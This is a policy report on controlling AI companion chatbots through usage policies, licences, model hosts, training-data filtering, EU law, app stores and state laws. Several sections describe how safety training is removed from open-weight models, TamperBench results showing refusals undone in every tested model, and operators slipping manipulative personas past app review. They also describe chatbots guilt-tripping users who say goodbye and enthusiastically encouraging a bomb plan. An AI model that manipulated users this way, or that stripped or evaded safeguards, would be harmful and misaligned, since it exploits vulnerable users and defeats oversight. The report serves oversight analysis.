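Monitoring means another company processes very private conversations. Google keeps paying customers' prompts and replies for a limited period to detect violations and meet legal duties. On the free service, human reviewers may read them after Google has separated them from the customer's account, though customers in the EU, the UK and Switzerland get the paid terms even on the free service. Anthropic applies its policy to an app's end users as well as its operator, but the operator doesn't have to tell users that the app runs on Claude. Users could therefore be bound by, and monitored under, the rules of a company they don't know is involved. Counting suspicious farewells by account would be less intrusive than having staff read chats, because staff would only need to look at a conversation if the count was abnormal. It would still be surveillance, and operators should at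 least have to say who carries it out.

Another objection is that private companies are making rules for everyone. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect people, and it decides appeals itself. Anthropic's ban on erotic chats applies to consenting adults in every country where it sells Claude. Neumann and colleagues note that a rule built into a global model to satisfy one government can affect people in countries that never adopted it, and that governments may press companies to add or remove restrictions. The objection seems stronger against broad rules on lawful speech than against narrow ones, such as a rule against chatbots trying to make users feel guilty after they say goodbye.

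The objection is also weaker if operators can easily switch suppliers, but that weakens the control too. FoloToy already had a second supplier before OpenAI suspended it. A solo operator with a library of character cards could probably change models in an afternoon. An established firm like Portola, which has tuned its product to one model, has more to lose.

Suspension can leave users worse off, because an operator that loses access to one of the safer closed models might replace it with one that did far worse in Liao and colleagues' tests. This risk favours starting with a warning and a deadline when the operator seems willing to fix the problem, though it doesn't justify tolerating every violation.

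OpenAI doesn't allow customers to use its models' output to train a substitute. An operator who wants to move a character from OpenAI to an open-weight model therefore may not train the new model on the old one's replies, although OpenAI would have trouble noticing if the training happened on the operator's own machines.

### Which deployments this reaches

Usage policies and monitoring fully cover only the first of the four deployments, the app that calls a closed model through an API. Even there, the model's provider sees the conversation but not the rest of the app, and a suspended operator may return under a new account. Anthropic explicitly forbids this, but the ban is hard to enforce when an email address and a credit card are enough to sign up.

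An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no account with the model developer, so there is nothing to suspend.

On a website where users attach their own model, the account with the model's provider usually belongs to the user. OpenAI could close that account, but the site and its library of characters would stay online. If the site supplies the connection itself, it may need permission. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models have needed approval since 20 November 2026. An app doesn't fall under this requirement merely because OpenAI's models power its features. It's unclear how OpenAI would treat a site that only passes along requests from each user's own account. Anthropic prohibits unauthorized reselling and proxying.

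A person running an altered model at home sends no requests to the model developer, which therefore has nothing to monitor or refuse.

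## When the weights are public: licences, model hosts and built-in resistance

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw every copy, according to a warning from the International AI Safety Report quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). People have downloaded Chinese open-weight language models alone more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The developer can still set licence terms or try to train in safeguards that survive changes to the model, and the sites that distribute the weights can refuse to carry some files.

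### Licences

Some earlier licences had rules on conduct. DeepSeek's October 2023 licence, which also covered the original DeepSeek-V3, forbade anyone to exploit a group's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or mental characteristics, in order to "materially distort the behavior" of its members in a harmful way. An app that played on teenagers' loneliness to stop them logging off could well have broken this rule. Operators also had to impose the same restrictions on their own users. Tencent's *开源软件信息*, a page of software notices, reproduces the licence in full.

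DeepSeek dropped the rule in later releases. It published R1 and an updated V3 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. Tencent made a similar change. Its 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large included an acceptable use policy and excluded the EU. In August 2026, Tencent released Hy4 preview under Apache 2.0 (van Weelie, 2026, *Tencent releases Hy4 preview*), which, like MIT, is a standard licence with no rules on what people use the material for.

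The newer custom licences mostly protect revenue because, as TMTPost's *免费的代价* explains, whoever runs the servers collects the money once the weights are public. In the table, GLM's terms come from TMTPost, DeepSeek's and Qwen's from CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models*, and Devstral's from Willison (2026), who also quotes Kimi K3's main clause. MiniMax publishes its licence with the model, and Meta's policy for the older Llama 4 is in ScanCode LicenseDB, a licence archive.

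| Model | Licence | Conditions on use |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MIT | None |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Hy4 preview | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI's own | Large businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement; very large products must display the model's name |
| Devstral 2 | Modified MIT | Closed to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million |
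| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Commercial users must notify MiniMax and display a label; products earning over $20 million a year need written permission; five prohibited uses |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | No deceiving others; no presenting output as human; users must learn of known dangers |

MiniMax prohibits five uses: unlawful content, military purposes, exploiting or harming minors, harmful disinformation, and discrimination or hate speech. A companion that manipulates children might breach the rule on minors, but no rule covers one that manipulates adults. Meta's policy comes closer, because it arguably requires an operator to tell users if its own tests show that a companion's farewell line keeps people from leaving.

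MiniMax's commercial terms may be more useful than its list of prohibited uses, because they could at least show who is building on the model. Chai Research, which has a reported revenue of $70 million a year, would need MiniMax's written permission to run its app on M3. MiniMax could make decent treatment of users a condition of that permission, though nothing in the licence suggests that it will. Under Kimi K3's terms, Chai wouldn't need an agreement, because it uses models in its own app and doesn't sell access to them. It also wouldn't have to display the Kimi K3 name, which is required only from $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users.

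Developers say little about enforcement, so it is hard to tell whether any has enforced a licence against a companion app. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers, open and closed, disclosed how they enforced their use policies.

To act against an app, a developer would first have to learn that the app used its model, and none of the five companion apps in the Trinity College Dublin audit disclosed which model it used. The developer would then probably have to sue, because it has no account to close. DeepSeek's old licence reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but weights on an operator's own server can run without contacting DeepSeek. The licence also sent disputes to the courts in Hangzhou. Suing a solo operator like Noé Campo would cost far more than the developer could recover.

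### What model hosts remove

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts models for download, can delete a file without going to court. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary, the company bans unlawful content and all sexual material involving minors. It expects users to reduce the risk of certain kinds of misuse before they upload a model, and it can remove files or close accounts. It also has a "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag, which ConductAtlas describes as a way to restrict access to models rather than remove them.

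Hugging Face evidently tolerates models altered to remove their refusals. On 31 May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the site listed more than 6,000 of them, compared with about 600 in 2024. The figure covers only the most common removal technique, so the total is higher. But it counts uploads, not users, and a single popular model can have many altered versions. Removing refusals used to take expertise, but now even a beginner can do it quickly and cheaply.

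Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre backed by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some of these models respond to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm. He worries more about this encouragement than about the information, especially when the user has no other social contact. Such encouragement is an extreme form of the excessive agreement already seen on Character.AI.

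Model hosts have trouble enforcing even their clearest rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found models on the site built to make pornographic images of female celebrities, although Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. In July 2026, OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* recorded a test by the group AI Forensics in which seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without the testers trying to get round any safeguard.

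When a host bans models, users may move the files elsewhere. Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models of real people in 2025 and gave uploaders some notice. Its users organized an archive, much of which ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he is already preparing in case hosts take altered models down.

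A blanket ban would also affect legitimate users. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that models without refusals help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. A narrower rule could cover only models built or advertised for a harmful purpose. GitHub, a large code-sharing site, has a policy called *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* that works roughly like this. GitHub looks at a project's configuration, marketing and documentation, and at the outside sites it links to.

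A model host that banned manipulation would catch a model advertised as a girlfriend who never lets you log off, but not an ordinary model that an operator downloads and then gives the same character with a few lines of text.

Hosts that run models for customers have more control because they could monitor prompts and replies, much as OpenAI does. They matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a solo operator would almost certainly rent access. But on the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at the same price, so an operator that lost its account with one could switch to another within minutes. Chai also showed with GPT-J that a companion chatbot doesn't need a model that large.

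### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

If neither the licence nor the host can stop someone from altering a model, the developer might try to make the alteration fail. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safety training harder to undo. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with such a defence added. They altered each model in nine ways and looked for the settings that did the most damage to its safety training. They counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

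None of the 21 models kept its refusals. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful compliance, every model's worst result was above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps (updates to the weights) of hostile retraining, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. The tests measured refusals and not conduct, but a trained habit of saying goodbye politely is probably no harder to remove than a trained refusal to help with a crime.

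Developers can also filter a subject out of the training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text relevant to biological weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. One version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, between 8% and 9% of the total. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

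The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They still did poorly on questions about the subject after up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text about it. That is more than ten times as much retraining as earlier methods had withstood.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by deleting individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The method worked better on larger models. For the largest, it slowed learning in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

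In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, however, models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Adding a second defence prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

### Would filtering work against manipulation?

Filtering training data probably wouldn't make a model harder to retrain for manipulation, judging by O'Brien and colleagues' explanation of why filtering worked for biology. They distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. Manipulation seems much more like toxicity than like virology. When O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful material, those models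 weren't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones.

Manipulative text would be very hard to separate out. A list of technical terms picks out most writing on pathogens, but "before you go" and "I'll miss you" appear in novels, film scripts, letters and advice columns. Removing every passage in which one person makes another feel guilty would remove a good part of literature. It could also make the model worse at recognizing manipulation. Two teams that filtered toxic text suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. A companion chatbot should also be able to tell a user that a partner's messages are coercive.

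Retraining a filtered model to produce clingy dialogue would also be much cheaper than retraining it on weapons-related biology. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for an attacker in the biology case, since the research collection of questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce. An operator who wants clingy dialogue can have a language model write it, or use its own customers' chats. The operator may not even need to retrain, because a sentence on a character card can describe the behaviour and a filtered model can still follow its prompt.

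This is an argument by analogy, because neither filtering study tried to remove manipulation. Someone could test it directly by training two models, one of them on data without emotionally coercive dialogue, and measuring how much retraining each needs before it starts making users feel guilty.

Adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared the two for text about AI systems. Filtering brought only marginal gains over adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI, and the researchers judged those gains too small to justify the effort. A developer could likewise add stories in which companions let people leave. That might improve the default behaviour of every persona built on the model, but the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement would last if an operator trained the model against it.

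Filtering for attitudes also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A keyword filter can remove a historical event from a model's knowledge. A filter subtle enough to find emotional pressure in ordinary prose would be a classifier, which can remove a whole viewpoint.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

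The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Someone who modifies the model can also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines, summarized in its *General FAQ*, set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. *General-purpose AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, points out that this is only a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

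Almost no companion operator will reach the threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. O'Brien and colleagues' heaviest retraining used 300 million tokens on models originally trained on 550 billion. For a given model, computing power grows roughly in line with the amount of text, so this was about 0.05% of the original training. Reaching the threshold would have taken some 600 times as much, and removing refusals takes far less than they used. A regulator could still argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing power it took. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

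Even someone who modifies a model and counts as a provider only has to document their own changes and the new training data. Those records would help an investigator, but the requirement doesn't restrict how the character treats people.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to TMTPost. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

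Original developers can avoid some of the paperwork by using a free and open-source licence, but Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify because of its revenue clause. The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce those risks whether or not the weights are public. That duty is the more promising part of the law for companion users, because it applies before release, while the developer can still change the model.

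### The case for open weights

Privacy is a strong reason to run a companion at home. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) makes the general point that local use matters to people with strict privacy needs, and few conversations are more private than those with a companion. Campo can read every chat on Seewa AI, whereas someone who runs a model on a home computer does not have to let anyone else see the conversation.

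Researchers depend on open weights too. Hossain and colleagues couldn't have altered 21 models without them, and Liao and colleagues built their guard for companion apps on an open-weight model. Outsiders can test such a model without asking its developer, whereas OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing of its services.

Another argument concerns who makes the rules. The developer of the refusal-removing tool complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency with an obvious interest in the matter, says that closed models create an oligopoly. Hugging Face argues in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that openness decentralizes power, but admits that it reduces control over risk. Openness also has practical benefits. People's Daily describes Sea-Lion v4, a model built in Singapore on Alibaba's open Qwen to suit the languages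 of Southeast Asia.

Developers also have commercial reasons to publish model weights. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model.

Much of the risk comes from models that people have already downloaded, which a new licence or a better defence would not affect. NPR cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. That gap matters for cyberattacks but hardly at all for companions, because the existing open models are already good enough. Restricting future releases would therefore give up some of the benefits of openness but do little to limit an operator content with last year's model.

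### Which deployments each instrument reaches

| Instrument | App calling a closed model | Store app running open weights | Site where users attach a model | Altered model at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Doesn't apply; API terms do | Binds the operator, if it has a relevant rule and the developer learns of the breach | Binds whoever runs the model | Binds the user, with no realistic enforcement |
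| Host that stores weights | No | Until the download | Until the download | Until the download |
| Host that runs models | No | If the operator rents from one | If the user connects to one | No |
| Filtered training data | Specialist knowledge only | Specialist knowledge only | Specialist knowledge only | Specialist knowledge only |
| EU duties on modifiers | Almost never | Only after very heavy retraining | Only for a firm that retrains very heavily | No, unless the user also puts the model on the market |

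An altered model run at home is the hardest of the four to control, but nobody earns money from a longer conversation. The user writes the character and can delete it. The danger is mainly to people who are already isolated or in crisis, because such a model may encourage anything they propose. An app that runs open weights on its own servers is a worse problem for rules against manipulation, because the operator profits when users stay and can change anything about the model without users being able to see what changed.

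## App stores and payment firms

Chai Research trains its own companion models, so no outside model developer can cut off its service. But it distributes its app through Apple's App Store and Google Play, and either Apple or Google could remove the app from its store. Stores can do this regardless of whose model an app runs or how the model's weights are licensed.

To get an app into Apple's store, an operator opens a developer account, submits the app and answers a questionnaire that determines its age rating. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app before release, so the operator has to supply a working login and keep its servers running during the review. After release, Apple can demand changes, remove the app or expel the operator. Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of notices to developers, says that in 2025 the company blocked more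 than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed more than 193,000 accounts for fraud and abuse. Those totals cover apps of every kind.

### What the stores' rules cover

Apple bans overtly sexual material. If an app carries user-made content, its operator must filter that content, let people report it, block abusive users and publish contact details. These rules probably apply to the characters that users write for each other on services like Character.AI. Such apps must also mark anything that exceeds their age rating and use verified or declared ages to keep younger users away from it.

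Apple tightened these rules twice in 2026. In June it told operators that if Apple finds prohibited content, they must remove it and submit a plan to improve, or they may lose their place in the store (MacRumors, *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps*, 2026). In October (on the 16th, according to ConductAtlas) it explicitly added nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, to the content that apps must prevent and remove.

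Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. Google holds operators responsible for what their chatbots produce, including content that can deceive users. An older copy of the policy also required apps to let users report offensive replies without leaving the app. In August 2026, Google executive Aquino reaffirmed in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that Google Play prohibits nonconsensual intimate imagery.

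Most of these rules concern content. Apple's Developer Code of Conduct prohibits operators from preying on users or using manipulative practices, but its examples are mainly about money and data, such as tricking people into purchases. Google's rule on deception may not apply to a character who says "please don't go", because saying that doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. Apple's June update barred unsolicited messages in Live Activities, the updating panels on an iPhone's lock screen, but that is much narrower than a ban on "I miss you" notifications.

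One Apple rule could make companion apps less secretive about which models they use. In November 2025, 9to5Mac reported, Apple clarified that apps must disclose where they share personal data, including with third-party AI, and get explicit permission first. An app that sends chats to a closed model would presumably have to name the company receiving them, yet none of the five apps in the Trinity College Dublin audit named such a company.

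### The 489 companion apps

In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) searched both app stores in October 2025 for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend", collecting up to 249 results per search. They kept apps whose store pages advertised a persistent character, free-form conversation and generative AI, and dropped those offering only task-focused characters, such as a tattoo designer. This left 489 apps, 70 of them in both stores. The study excluded general assistants like ChatGPT, although some people use them for company.

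Brigham and colleagues considered both the harm an app could do to its own user and the harm a malicious user could do to someone else with the app's features. In December one researcher tested 30 of the apps by signing up, sending a fixed script of nine messages and then trying to delete the account. The sample consisted of the ten apps with the most reviews, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten from the remaining 90%.

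Two apps displayed messages pleading with the researcher not to leave a chat and suggesting that leaving would be cruel to the character. The messages were on the app's exit screen, so a filter on the model's replies would not catch them. Twelve apps had levels that rose with use, and some gave users virtual currency for watching adverts or spending time in the app.

The threat to other people came mostly from images. Fourteen apps could build a companion from someone's photo, and five of these also let the user control the companion's body, pose or clothing. For ethical reasons, Brigham and colleagues didn't try to make sexual images of real people, but the apps had the features needed to do so.

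The study also gives reasons to doubt what operators tell the stores. Several apps asked new users about their sexual interests or which gender they preferred, but only one declared that it collected "sensitive info". Five of the 24 apps with an adult rating never asked the user's age. On an iPhone, Chai's app tried to send something sexually explicit in reply to "Hi", though it first asked the user to confirm their age.

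Each app got one short scripted conversation per device, so the study is better evidence of which features the apps have than of how often their characters misbehave.

### Ratings and removals

Apple's and Google's app stores often gave the same companion app different age ratings. Replika, Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz were all rated 17+ in Apple's store but Teen (suitable from 13) in Google's.

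Since 16 November 2026, Apple has asked developers in its age-rating questionnaire whether their app includes a virtual companion "that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Any app that does is rated at least 18+, and developers must answer for all apps by 12 January 2027. The rule seems sensible, but it depends on honest answers, and a purely friendly companion could keep a lower rating even if it pressured users to keep talking to it. Google's *Policy announcement* (2025) requires apps with matchmaking, dating or gambling features to block minors, but doesn't list AI companions.

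Removals are harder to trace. Brigham and colleagues collected 881 listings in October 2025, and 31 were gone when they classified them, mostly in November. They couldn't tell whether the stores or the operators had removed them, and some of those listings may not have been for companions. MacRumors notes that Apple has threatened to remove Grok, whose iPhone app includes companion characters, under its rule on user-generated content. This was probably because of the sexualized images of real people that Grok produced in January 2026, not anything its companions said.

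### A persona that changes after approval

Apple reviews the app that an operator submits, but the persona is usually text on the operator's server. The operator can rewrite it without submitting an update.

Apple's October rules prohibit operators from adding features that weren't in the version Apple reviewed. Adding an image generator a week after approval would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether changing a chatbot's persona from a cheerful friend to a jealous lover would, because the app's function is still chat. Apple acknowledges that some operators hide harmful content until their apps pass review.

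An app can apparently change a great deal while keeping the same store listing. AI Chat GPTalk, a companion app that Google rated suitable for everyone, has a store ID containing "videodownloaderforfacebook", so the listing probably began as a different product.

Review also misses much plainer violations. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found apps that could undress people in photos just by searching both stores for words like "nudify", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). A store that misses those apps is unlikely to notice a chatbot that guilt-trips users when they say goodbye.

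Stores could do much better by testing apps after release. Repeating De Freitas and colleagues' test of 200 goodbyes on each of the 489 apps would take about 98,000 short conversations, which Apple or Google could easily afford to run every month. These tests could catch a persona that became manipulative after approval, although an operator might learn to recognise the test accounts.

The stores have a financial reason not to scrutinise companion apps closely. Apple takes a commission on purchases made inside apps, so a companion that keeps people subscribed earns money for Apple as well as for its operator. In Taiwan, for example, the standard rate fell from 30% to 26% on 31 October 2026.

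### Laws that make stores check ages

Several American states want app stores to check ages because a single check can cover every app on a phone. Texas's SB 2420 requires stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase.

A district court blocked the Texas law, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let it take effect during the appeal because the state was likely to succeed (Law360, *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*). Apple began applying it to new accounts in Texas on 4 June 2026, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit had heard arguments by early August, and the outcome depends on how it legally defines app stores, according to Sellers (2026, *A court is weighing whether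 Texas can require age checks for*). The law is in force for now, but the court could still strike it down.

| State | What the law does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Stores verify age and get parental consent | In force since June 2026 for new Apple accounts, with an appeal under way |
| Alabama | Regulates app stores; the state is consulting parents on the rules | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; Apple and Google's trade group has sued |
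| Utah and Louisiana | Stores verify age and get parental consent | Passed in 2025 |
| California | Devices ask for an age at setup and pass an age bracket to apps, without checking documents | Passed in 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |

The Alabama entry comes from *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (Everett, 2026). *Apple's App Store Now Requires Age Verification, But Only In One State* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Texas was still the only state where Apple required age verification.

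For companion apps, the most useful part is that the store shares what it learns. In Texas, an operator can ask Apple for a user's age category and pass it to the model, which could then apply rules such as OpenAI's for teenagers. (Whether operators have to check ages themselves is a separate legal question.)

The Texas law also requires a parent's consent to "significant changes" in an app. Replacing a homework tutor with a romantic partner ought to count, but Apple lets operators decide which changes are significant.

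Age verification puts users' privacy at risk, including that of adults. Brigham and colleagues point out that age-check systems collect face scans and identity documents, and that several have already leaked data. Checking once at the store seems better than handing documents to dozens of small companion apps, but either way someone holds records that link a person's identity to the apps they use. A teenager can also avoid the store's check by using a chatbot's website.

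### Payment firms

Websites that charge their users still need someone to process the payments. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for banks, and small sites usually sign up through those banks or their processors. A network can fine a bank for a site's violations, so the bank often finds it safer to drop a doubtful site than to defend it.

Mastercard's 2021 rules for adult sites require them to verify the age and identity of everyone shown in their material, and to review it before publication. These rules make sense for photos and videos of real people, but a text-only AI girlfriend depicts no real person whose age or identity a site could verify.

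Payment firms can still act against AI services they consider too risky. 404 Media reported that the model-sharing site Civitai banned AI models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Civitai also lost its card processor that May because it allowed explicit AI-generated material, but it stayed online and offered other ways to pay, including cryptocurrency.

Critics call this unaccountable private censorship, and they have a good case. In July 2025 the game store Steam removed some adult games, and a smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult titles from search. Both attributed their decisions to payment companies, which an Australian campaign group had been lobbying. Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions, but Steam's owner, Valve, replied that its payment processors had cited Mastercard's rules. The creator of a lawful game couldn't find out which firm had made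 the decision or appeal against it.

Payment firms are poorly placed to police how chatbots treat people, because they see charges but not conversations. Card networks penalise businesses whose customers dispute too many charges, which could hurt a companion site that makes cancelling difficult. But a customer who is attached to a character and keeps paying has no charge to dispute, even if the chatbot treats them badly.

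Payment firms seem better suited to enforcing a decision that a court or regulator has already made in public. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms to stop serving a site that breaks its rules, but the Act doesn't cover many companion chatbots.

### How much happens on the open web

Apple tells operators who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet", and many run their services as websites instead, including Seewa AI, HereHaven and OpenCharacter.

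People in Britain make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to companion sites, according to *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025). The paper, by researchers at four British universities, used web traffic from January to March 2025 for 110 services. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported the figure, describing it as an analysis linked to work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

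The figure overstates the traffic to dedicated companion sites. Seven of the 110 services are general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and Qian and colleagues counted a share of their visits as companionship. They also report 5.2 million monthly British visits to romantic and sexual companion sites, or 44% of the market. That percentage is consistent with the visit count only if the market excludes general chatbots, in which case all the dedicated sites together receive about 12 million visits a month.

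The rest depends on what share of general chatbot use counts as companionship. Qian and colleagues say they used a range from 3.4%, based on Anthropic's data, to 39.8%, based on OpenAI's. But their 46 million matches a share of 17.3%, which they also derived from OpenAI's study. The table works backwards from their totals.

| Share of general chatbot use counted as companionship | General chatbots, UK visits a month | Dedicated companion sites | Total |
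|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 7 million | 12 million | 19 million |
| 17.3% | 34 million | 12 million | 46 million |
| 39.8% | 79 million | 12 million | 91 million |

With the lower bound that they say they chose, the total would have been about 19 million.

App stores can still reach some of the services behind the 12 million visits, because companies like Character.AI offer both a website and an app. The 5.2 million visits to romantic and sexual sites are probably a better measure of what the stores can't reach, since Apple wouldn't accept the most explicit of these sites as apps. Both figures count visits rather than people and predate Character.AI's ban on under-18s. Companion apps are also widely used. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) estimates that English-language ones have 68 million monthly users worldwide.

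### What this adds in each deployment

App stores can set conditions for an app like Tolan, which calls a closed OpenAI model through an API, but OpenAI can already do that. Stores matter more for an app that runs open weights on its own servers, because they may be the only companies able to stop its distribution to phones. Even then, an operator whose app is removed from a store can often keep serving people through a browser, and in the EU and Japan it can also use a rival app marketplace. Apple has applied its rules on hidden features and honest age ratings to apps in those marketplaces, but not its general ban on sexual material.

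A website where users attach their own model does not need an app store. Payment firms can put pressure on the site if it charges users, as they did with Civitai, but they have little influence over one that is free or takes cryptocurrency. People who run an altered model at home usually download the weights for free, without going through an app store or a payment firm.

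## Laws that bind the chatbot's operator

A company that moves its companion app from OpenAI's API to downloaded weights no longer has to follow OpenAI's usage policies, but it has the same legal duties in New York or California. Those states regulate the finished product, whatever model or persona it uses. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reviews twelve state laws, all of which bind whoever deploys the chatbot to the public.

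A law that binds the operator can cover parts of an app that the model developer never sees, such as daily rewards, notifications and the reward model that picks the most engaging draft. It can also burden operators that have trouble complying. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that firms that license a chatbot from someone else may have little view of its design or control over it. These firms would have to filter the replies or find a better-behaved model, so the laws may put some commercial pressure on developers without binding them.

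### New York's twelve forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if it isn't designed or sold as a companion. The law therefore covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. New York's earlier companion law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. According to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, it applies to systems that remember past interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

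S9051B exempts chatbots that a business uses internally. It also exempts those offered solely for customer service, or for productivity, research or technical help, but only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. Few language models could meet that condition, since most will discuss almost anything if a user insists. A coding assistant that answers a question about a break-up would probably lose its exemption. S9051B has no separate exemption for games or tutoring.

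The law then lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. California's SB 1119, signed seven weeks earlier, has similar rules for children, though it requires operators only to take "reasonable measures" against most of the conduct in the right-hand column.

| New York bars a chatbot from | Nearest California rule for children |
|---|---|
| Suggesting it is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions | No claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
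| Claiming or implying a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user | No romantic interest; no claims of special understanding based on a unique relationship |
| Presenting replies as its own opinions, or making emotional appeals | No encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
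| Raising the user's emotions unprompted | None |
| Using health or personal details from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory off by default, with looser rules from age 16 |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | Regular, age-appropriate notices that it is AI |
| Any other deceptive or companionship-simulating feature that the attorney general adds by regulation | None |
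| Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No encouraging these, or harm to other people |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | No discouraging the child from seeking help; no help with hiding use |
| Optimizing engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child must return often |
| Sexually explicit material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

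The first New York rule restricts personas directly, because it covers fictional characters. A history app that lets a pupil interview Abraham Lincoln seems to break it, as does a language tutor playing a rude waiter. A robot character with no feelings would be allowed.

The instruction "When the user says goodbye, say you will be hurt" is also clearly unlawful here, since it produces both a claim of human emotion and an emotional appeal. But the line "I want to say one more thing", which kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, may be legal because it claims no feelings and no relationship. The rule on engagement might cover it, but only if the line overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, which is less likely when the operator has set few of them. The attorney general could try to close this gap by regulation.

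### Users of unknown age

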